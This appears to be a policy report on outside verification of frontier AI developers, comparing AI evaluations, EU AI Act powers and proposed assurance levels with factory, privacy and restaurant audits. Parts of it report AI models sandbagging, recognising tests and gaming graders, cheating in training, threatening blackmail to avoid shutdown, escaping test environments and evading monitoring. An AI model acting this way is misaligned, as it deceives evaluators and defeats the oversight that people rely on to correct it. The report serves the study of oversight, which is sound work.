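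A low score on such a version is still ambiguous because the model may have failed on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. METR said its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) uses this example to argue that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. Raw reasoning can reveal a plan to fail, but a model may not write that plan down.

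Deeper access also helps evaluators assess rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, but if users ask the same question a million times, the model will give the answer about 100 times. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, can calculate the chance of that answer directly. Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and evaluators with full access can search the model's internal state for signs of dishonesty.

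The lower rows of the table concern the company more than the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of information about the company. For safety measures, these levels range from a list of the measures, through figures for how well the filters work, to direct access to the filters and their training data. For internal test results, a company making minimal disclosure may give only yes-or-no assurances. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was more useful than none, but readers of METR's report still had to trust OpenAI that it was true.

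Verifiers can skip levels of access. For example, an auditor checking a company's promise to delay risky releases could interview staff and read the minutes of release meetings without access to the model's weights.

### What tests of the final model miss

If an outside evaluator first sees a model just before release, internal deployment may already have caused harm. Internal agents often have permissions that a customer would not get, such as the ability to edit the company's code or start training runs, so a harmless answer in a test does not show what the same model could do with those permissions. Brundage and colleagues describe a wider "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation.

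The model can also change between the test and the release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute suggests testing in stages. It considers doing most of the work on "proxy" models that are available earlier and resemble the version the company will release, though it says researchers still have to work out how similar the proxies must be. It would also test again when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds an important new tool, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out the model's abilities.

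More tests will not help much if the model recognises them. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model able to tell tests from real use could appear harmless to evaluators and behave differently afterwards. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that models have searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what would satisfy the grader. Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, puts this awareness at 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The higher figure comes from unreleased models, so it may not apply to the models people use.

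Models probably recognise some kinds of test more often than others. Evaluators often have to invent elaborate scenarios to see whether a model would sabotage its developer, and those scenarios may be the easiest to recognise. If recognition were spread evenly, a rate of 20.6 per cent would distort the results only slightly. A model that misbehaved in 5 per cent of real situations, but never when it recognised a test, would still misbehave in about 4 per cent of tests. Hobbhahn also reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. This suggests that some good test results depend on the model knowing it is in a test. To repeat the experiment, an outside evaluator would need to alter the model's reasoning or internal state, which a customer cannot do.

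### Time, and what the developer sees of the test

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses, because they must rely on existing tests and seldom have time to repeat a failed one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

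Developers have some reason to object to longer evaluations, which tie up staff and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that evaluators end up testing the wrong version. Saved checkpoints help because a developer can let evaluators start on an earlier version and spend their last few days checking what has changed. That would shorten the delay to the release without cutting total testing time.

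A developer that hosts the model can normally record every question an evaluator asks and could then train its next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators therefore need privacy too, especially for tests they have kept secret. The UK institute lists guarantees against logging as one way to protect a test. With such a guarantee, the developer would still know about the evaluation but not what the evaluators will look for, which removes much of the advantage of advance notice.

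### Trade secrets and security

Developers have serious reasons for keeping outsiders away from their models. A competitor or hostile government with stolen weights would have the finished model without paying to train it. Charnock and colleagues report that even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator's notes on how to get past a model's safeguards would help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally pass technical knowledge between them.

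An evaluator can examine the weights without taking a copy by running approved kinds of analysis through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats to such remote work and the safeguards both sides need. For more sensitive material, the evaluator can work in a secure room at the company, on a company computer with no outside connection. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and records of who opened which file. Other industries already use such controls.

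Apollo Research argues that a third party could review the sensitive records of a training run and publish only its conclusion, which would support the developer's claim without revealing how it trained the model. This resembles managed access in a nuclear plant. It also requires readers to trust the evaluator completely, because they can't check its reasoning. For material too sensitive to share directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few members of the audit team on site, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary by the developer's own model would need checking against a random sample of the originals, since the model might omit something or have the same blind spots as the company.

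These controls can weaken a check if the developer runs them alone. On a company computer, the developer may be able to see which files the evaluator opens and infer what the evaluator suspects. An escort who sits in on interviews will discourage staff from speaking freely. The developer and evaluator could give the access records to someone they both trust to release them only if a leak occurs. Cryptographic methods may eventually let evaluators run calculations on data they cannot see, but Charnock and colleagues say these tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use.

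Staged access is more practical in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access with basic information for a minor update, grey-box access when capabilities jump, and white-box access for a very large advance or where the release decision depends on the results. One weakness is that someone has to judge the size of the advance beforehand, and the developer knows most about that. Access could also depend on findings, with an unexplained result entitling the evaluator to the next level. Nuclear inspectors can similarly use a question about a state's declaration to seek access to places they would not otherwise visit.

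### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission now has the legal power to obtain some of this access. Under the AI Act, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the information it requested from the developer is not enough to judge compliance with the law. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

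The Act itself mentions only access through software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, gives the detail. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may now demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and may inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

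The Commission decides what it needs and sets the deadline, but its request must state the purpose, the reasons and the period for providing access. Before making a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The developer will therefore always know that an evaluation is coming, so the power to stop logging matters a great deal.

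Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, also criticised the draft for setting no length for evaluations and not expressly covering versions of a model without safeguards. The final text has the same two gaps. It does forbid technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission could argue that this covers a filter that hides dangerous abilities. The list of access methods covers the model and its systems but does not mention interviews with staff or their messages. The Commission can request documents, but these requests are of little help in learning about things that nobody wrote down.

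The Act's reach is most in doubt for models not yet on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the agents behind the summer's incidents were taking part in tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach in these cases. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission could investigate after an escape but could not use the Act to inspect the test environment beforehand.

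The Commission has so far relied mainly on written questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, covering model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, it can proceed to an evaluation. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

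Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added, in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. To find incidents that a developer does not know about, investigators would also need evidence that the developer does not control, such as logs from other companies whose systems its agents had entered.

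## What is examined and against what standard

An honest verifier with good access can still leave people with a false belief if it examines something other than what they rely on. Several of the best-known failures of outside checking happened this way, including two in clothing factories.

### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Social auditors had checked at least two of the five clothing factories inside against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a programme run by European retailers and brands. The code dealt with wages, working hours, child labour and workplace safety. Auditors using such a code look at payrolls and time records, interview workers, and walk the floor to count fire extinguishers and exits.

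They did not check whether the building was structurally sound. The owner had added floors without proper permission, and the factories ran heavy machines and generators in a building meant for shops and offices. The day before the collapse, cracks appeared and an engineer who saw them said the building was unsafe. A bank and the shops on the lower floors closed, but the garment workers returned the next morning because their managers had ordered them to.

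The initiative said afterwards that its audits did not cover the structure of buildings. That was true, but anyone who assumed that "safety at work" included the building's structure would have been wrong about the greatest danger there, even though every line of the audit reports could have been accurate. The auditors could not have seen the cracks, but a structural engineer could have asked for the plans and permits. After the collapse, brands and unions signed a safety agreement that sent structural engineers into factories.

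### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions published by the American nonprofit Social Accountability International. RINA relied on a local firm for the inspection.

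SA8000 covers health and safety, so fire was within its scope. Yet locked exits and barred windows trapped many of the workers. In 2020 a Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire, but that does not explain why people could not get out. RINA has denied responsibility.

One weakness was the standard, which at the time required a company to provide "a safe and healthy workplace environment" and to take effective steps against accidents. Two competent auditors could inspect the same factory and disagree about whether it met that requirement, but they would be much less likely to disagree about whether every exit on every floor opened from the inside without a key while people were working.

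Timing was another weakness. SA8000 certificates run for three years, with visits in between, but a door can be open on one shift and locked on the next. If the exits were open when the inspectors came, their finding was correct but soon out of date. Overlooking barred windows is harder to excuse, because they stay barred between visits and a fire-safety specialist would look for them.

### The Facebook assessments

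In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of deceiving users about how widely it shared their information. Under a settlement that became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to report on it every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments and concluded that, for the two years to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

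More than a year before that period ended, Facebook learned that an app developer had collected data about its users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

The main weakness of PwC's assessment of Facebook was its method, although PwC had plenty of time and the privacy programme was within its scope. Facebook's managers described their controls and stated that the controls worked, and PwC examined that statement. In 2018, Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, criticised assessments under FTC orders for relying so heavily on management's assertions. The standard was also loose, since the order required "reasonable" controls suited to the company's size and activities and let Facebook propose them.

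A control can work as described without protecting anyone. According to the FTC's complaint, Facebook dealt with the risk from outside apps largely by making developers agree to its terms. An assessor can confirm that every developer clicked "agree" and record that the control is operating. To find out whether developers followed the terms, the assessor would have to trace a sample of users' data after it left Facebook.

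In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle new charges. The new order requires the assessor to rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on the assertions of Facebook's managers.

### Making a claim testable

AI developers make claims at least as loose as "a safe and healthy workplace environment". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" ("evals" are evaluations). Customers probably take "safer" to mean something broader.

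Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside assessments around specific safety claims that the developer makes and the evaluators try to verify or falsify. The principles deal with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended it to have.

To make the claim "our model is safe" testable, a developer has to name a danger, such as the model interfering with the monitoring of its own work. The developer also has to specify which versions of the model the claim covers, where they were running and over what period, and what would count as interference. The claim might then read: "Between 1 July and 30 September, no model that our staff used as a coding agent tried to disable, evade or alter its monitoring." This is much narrower than "safe", but one log entry could prove it false. According to the announcement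 quoted by Zvi, Apollo will test a broader claim of the same kind at OpenAI, that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use".

The wording of a claim also determines how much evidence the evaluator needs. Suppose the coding agents ran 10 million sessions in those three months, and evaluators read 3,000 chosen at random and found no interference. If 0.1 per cent of all sessions contained interference, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5 per cent, by the same formula as for comprehension audits. The evaluators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that interference occurred in no more than about one session in 1,000. That could still be about 10,000 sessions, so they cannot say that it never happened. If they would recognise only half of the cases they read, the limit doubles to about 20,000.

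Evaluators can do better by using automated monitors to pick out suspicious sessions, but they must then test the monitors. The result also covers only monitored sessions, which was the gap METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the outsiders who reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in relied on other AI agents to search for harmful actions, and that they acknowledged this had its own limitations and biases.

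A developer that writes its own claims can choose easy ones. It might make three precise claims about its public chatbot and none about the agents that edit its code. An October 2026 post by Apollo Research sets out four claims that every safety case about scheming must make, so readers would notice if a developer left out one it could not support. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to define the measures and criteria themselves, and to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected.

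### Testing a model and auditing a company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces before release. It argues that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. An auditor of these practices wants to know, for instance, which agents may change production code, who can override a warning, and whether anyone did so last month. The answers are in permission settings, decision records and people's memories, and may not be in the model at all.

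Brundage and colleagues list several ways an auditor can make the abstraction error of judging a whole company by one component. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a research version with wider permissions runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so that the same model behaves differently. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request but completes it when it is split into harmless-looking steps across several conversations. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, so that a thief could copy them and run the model without any of the public safeguards.

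They therefore want auditors to examine three things together: the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware and its uses, and the way the company makes decisions. Examining the hardware helps auditors check whether the list of models is complete. If a developer's chips could have done 100 days of work and its records account for only 80, the missing 20 days might be due to poor record-keeping or an undisclosed training run.

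Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", which fall between a model test and an audit of practices. Outsiders would study the later stages of training through saved checkpoints, the tasks and rewards given to the model, and the model's attempts at those tasks. They would also study how the developer responded to warning signs. A model that cheated in training and stopped after a careful investigation deserves more trust than one that stopped because the developer removed the test it was failing, even though the finished models might behave identically in an evaluation.

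### The four AI Assurance Levels

The scale that Brundage and colleagues propose is meant to show readers how much an auditor has examined and how far the auditor had to rely on the company's word for the rest.

| Level | Scope and time | Main evidence | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system, over a few weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions through an interface, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
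| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months at least | Grey-box access, repeats of some internal tests, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | In principle everything the company does, over several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, accounts of computing use, authority to examine any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties, compromised hardware suppliers |
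| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its hardware, continuously | Tamper-evident logs, physical tests of hardware, unannounced inspections, several teams that share no tools or suppliers | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

A company might claim that it never uses a new model internally before the safety team has approved it. At AAL-1, an auditor would read the policy and ask the head of safety whether staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare approval dates with first use for a sample of models and interview engineers who had wanted to start early. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch deployments as they happened and use the computing accounts to look for unrecorded ones. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the company might have falsified those accounts, and would check the hardware.

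The two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. A very suspicious reader would still not rely on an AAL-3 result where the stakes were extreme. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for international agreements, such as one between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards, in which each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

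Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. The lowest annual contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund, about $10 million per company, would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits. At these prices, cost is a poor reason for a frontier developer to stop at AAL-1. Higher levels also require more independence, and from AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company has to pay.

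A single grade can hide uneven work, because each level combines a length of time, a degree of access and a set of methods. The review of OpenAI's monitoring system lasted three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but it examined internal agent traffic, which an AAL-1 audit would barely cover. PwC's assessments covered two years but relied heavily on management. Readers would learn more from a separate grade for each claim than from one grade for the whole engagement.

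### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a more modest role for outsiders. Its report on third-party assessments covers tests of models and their safeguards, and expressly excludes broader auditing. It sorts these assessments into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own evaluation. They may rerun the tests, particularly when a model has scored just below a danger threshold. They may also review the design, for example to decide whether a set of hacking puzzles measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. Or they may follow the argument from the results to the conclusion and look for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of the design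 cannot catch errors made while running the test, and that a review of the argument depends on documents describing how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they actually work. PwC's assessments of Facebook had much the same problem.

In robustness work, outsiders run their own tests or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. Because their methods differ from the developer's, they are less likely to miss the same things. But the result depends on the attackers' skill, and the forum concedes that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release. The forum also allows sufficiently independent staff of the developer to do some of this work, which would make that part a first-party check.

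Supplementation means helping the developer with its own assessment. A specialist in biological weapons might design a test that no one at the company could have written. This can greatly improve the company's work, but, as the forum more or less acknowledges, the specialist is not checking a claim. When a company says in a press release that it "worked with outside experts", it may not be describing any verification.

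The forum's approach is partly reasonable because few organisations can do the work, developers know their own systems best, and a thorough answer to a narrow question is more useful than a hurried review of the whole company. But the forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and developers would decide when to involve them and how deeply. An assessor given the minimum needed for a task cannot easily discover that it was the wrong task. A developer could commission all three kinds of assessment without any outsider examining who has the authority to override its safety team. The White House accord calls for an outside assessment of the company's controls, so testing what its models can do would not satisfy it.

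### Can AI tests support strong conclusions?

The main objection is that the science of AI evaluation is too weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to be sure results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluators have not worked out how to test even the simplest kind of AI effectively. Results are less reliable for a system built around a model than for the model alone, and less reliable still for several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

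Small choices in test design can change a model's score. In recommendations reported by Ryan, Anthropic warns that results may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the options. A model may handle the first message in a conversation well and go wrong by the fifth, so single-question tests can miss the danger. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that a user may get harmful information by rephrasing a request or gradually changing its context. For an agent, the result also depends on the "harness", the software that gives the model tools and tracks its work. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the harness can change how a system uses tools or recovers from mistakes.

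A tool's effect in real use can also be the opposite of what laboratory results led people to expect. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer over their tasks when they used AI tools. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's agents, but it shows the danger of predicting how useful a tool will be to people from how well it performs on its own.

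Tests can exaggerate danger too. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and removed the model's other options one by one until it resorted to blackmail. The experiment supports the claim that the model can blackmail someone under those conditions, but doesn't estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use. That July the UK AI Security Institute complained that many scheming evaluations relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. The researchers replied that extreme cases help to identify real dangers, which is fair as long as nobody treats those cases as predictions.

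Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify assumptions on which a reassuring test result depends: the developer has thought of all the important threats, the test tasks are good proxies for the real ones, and the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They believe many such assumptions cannot yet be justified, and that regulation based on evaluations should halt development when they are not. Applied strictly today, that rule might stop most frontier development, and they would probably regard this as a reason to take the lack of justification seriously.

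A verifier can report a limited finding. An AAL-1 auditor might write that three weeks of tests through an interface produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This states how long the tests lasted, what access the auditor had and what was tested, and it doesn't cover what a determined attacker could do in six months. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 28 earlier works, offers a template for reporting who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what resources they had, how the process was protected from interference, who reviewed the work, and what limitations and assumptions apply. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly argues that readers should be able to tell what an evaluator measured and how far the result applies elsewhere.

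The reply works better for some claims than for others. One confirmed case of a model disabling its monitor refutes the claim that it never does so, however artificial the other tests were, but a thousand harmless runs cannot prove that claim. Evaluators today can therefore be more confident when they report a failure than when they report that they found none. The objection is much weaker against claims about conduct, because the auditor does not have to predict anything. For example, an auditor with good records can determine whether the monitoring system covered every internal agent in September, even if nobody understands how the model thinks.

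However, limited findings are not enough for a regulator to decide whether to allow a release. Someone still has to judge how much risk remains in everything the verifier could not test. An evaluator that makes this judgement should report it separately from its measurements, so that a reader can accept the measurements and disagree with the judgement.

### Skills and minimum effort

The auditors at Rana Plaza would have needed an engineer, however long they spent on the payroll. AI audits need an even wider mix of people. The Frontier Model Forum says the field particularly lacks people who combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a subject such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. A biologist may not know how to draw out everything a model can do, while a machine-learning engineer may not recognise which of its answers would help in a laboratory. Neither is trained to notice that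 the minutes of a release meeting were written a week later, as an experienced financial auditor might.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the overall conclusion. This widens the range of skills but creates gaps between the areas the specialists cover. A security team may confirm that only approved staff can start an agent, and an alignment team may confirm that the monitor catches misbehaviour, while neither notices that one approved account runs its agents outside the monitor. Someone has to be paid to look for such problems.

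Even skilled auditors can end up working through a checklist. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and observe that auditors are easily drawn to what is most legible rather than what matters most for risk. A written policy is much easier to assess than whether engineers feel able to delay a launch, so an auditor with a fixed fee and a deadline has good reason to spend the time on the policy.

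Audited companies also adapt to the standard. If it rewards a high refusal rate, a developer can train the model to refuse more. Ryan cites Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every conversation about suicide, which would score well but fail people who need help. Anthropic recommends counting refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones, which makes the standard harder to game. A developer that knew the questions could still train for both measures, so auditors also need to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

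A detailed standard is easier to enforce than a vague one, but it also lets a company work out the minimum it has to do. A vague standard leaves room for judgement, which an auditor who wants to avoid conflict can use to be lenient. One way to combine them is to set a short list of specific requirements for every developer and reserve part of every audit, perhaps a fifth of the hours, for whatever the auditors choose to pursue. The company could prepare for the list, but it would not know in advance what else the auditors would examine.

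## What is published and what follows from it

If only the audited company sees a finding, the company may still fix the problem, but customers, regulators and the public cannot act on the finding. Publication is the factor p in the earlier formula for clean reports.

### Four kinds of output

| Output | What a relying party can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Who issued it, under which standard, for which site or product, and until when | How narrowly the holder passed, and what the verifier looked at |
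| Grade | How the holder compares with others and with its own past | Which failings lowered the grade |
| Summary | Whether the stated scope covers the claim, and what the verifier concluded | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and what the summary omits |
| Full report | Whether the conclusion follows from the methods and findings | Whether the verifier recorded everything, and recorded it accurately |

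A buyer checking on Ali Enterprises in August 2012 could have confirmed that the factory had an SA8000 certificate, but the certificate contained nothing about the exits. Certificates are most useful when the reader needs only a yes or no and already trusts the standard. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and means of deployment it covers, and the changes that would require a new check. A customer could then at least see whether the certificate applied to the product on sale.

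Grades make comparison easy, even when the evidence doesn't support it. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions, is 74 to 89. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better, though a league table would place it higher.

Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary of the audit report if the auditor attests that the summary is fair. The company's board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies would receive a lightly redacted version. The attestation would stop the company from quoting only the favourable paragraphs, but the public would still get a conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

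A full report lets other experts find mistakes and look for things the auditor was not asked about, but most people will never read one. A verifier therefore often has good reason to publish a simple grade along with the report, as when a restaurant's letter grade is posted in the window for diners and the inspection record is available to journalists and rival inspectors.

### Why silence should look bad

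Companies can often choose whether to publish, and according to a well-known argument in economics, nearly all of them will. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can conceal any data about his product but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that the missing data are very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year in a paper on warranties.

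Suppose ten companies have been audited and scored 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Readers know that every company has a score but not what it is. If nobody publishes, readers rate each company at the average, 55, so the five companies with 60 or more gain by publishing. The average of the remaining companies is then 30, so those with 40 and 50 gain by publishing too. The average falls again, to 20, and the company with 30 publishes, followed by the one with 20. Only the company with 10 has nothing to gain, and by then readers can work out its score. The company with 50 publishes a mediocre score because readers would otherwise assume a lower one.

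This fails if readers do not know which companies have been audited. A silent company may be hiding a bad result, or it may not have been audited. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. The table extends the example by adding unaudited companies whose true quality is spread across the same ten scores.

| Companies that have had an audit | Scores that audited companies withhold | How readers rate a silent company |
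|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 and 20 | 29 |
| 50% | 10 to 40 | 46 |
| 10% | 10 to 50 | 54 |

The readers in this example know what share of companies had an audit, and they are as sceptical as they should be about concealment. Even so, when half the companies have had an audit, readers rate a company that scored 10 at 46 if it doesn't publish its score. Companies that never had an audit are rated a little lower as a result, at 46 instead of 55.

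A public register would restore much of the pressure to publish if it listed each audit when the contract was signed, before anyone knew the result. Brundage and colleagues describe a public tracker that would show each AI company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. If the tracker also listed audits in progress, readers would notice when an audit ended without a published result and when a company shopped around for a favorable verifier.

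Readers are often less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants held information and chose whether to disclose it to others. Those with information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of AI audits get very little feedback of this kind, because audits are few and breaches may take years to emerge. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

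The best performers may also choose not to disclose their results. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades that restaurants could choose whether to post online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with lower grades generally disclosed less, but among those with an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants were countersignalling, or showing that they did not need to boast. A diner who followed Milgrom's advice and assumed the worst of restaurants without a posted grade would have avoided some of the cleanest kitchens. With compulsory publication, diners don't have to guess why a grade is missing.

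### Restaurant hygiene grades

One of the best-known tests of compulsory publication took place in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

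Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before 1998 a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B, which gave restaurants a new reason to clean up. Because higher scores might also have meant that inspectors had become more generous, Jin and Leslie checked hospital records and estimated that the cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent.

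Jin and Leslie also compared cities that made display compulsory with cities that had not yet done so, where restaurants received a card but did not have to display it. The difference in hygiene was small. This fits Milgrom's argument, since customers knew that every inspected restaurant had a card. Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may instead have been responding to an expectation that display would soon become compulsory.

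The hospital result became influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the result in 61 per cent of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019). The three researchers had also assumed the result was correct until they tried to design a similar trial for Seattle.

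Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California using data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained hospital records going back to 1983 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before restaurant grading began. A single large egg ranch seems to have been the main source. Cases then fell across the region as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

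Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that Jin and Leslie had wrongly assumed that admissions for food-borne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. One was falling and the other rising. The effect disappeared when Ho and colleagues corrected this error and used southern California as the comparison.

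Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title. They maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California but accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested this might be because the Los Angeles rules had also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. A spillover also does not easily explain why salmonella fell twice as much in Orange County as in Los Angeles, which had the grades.

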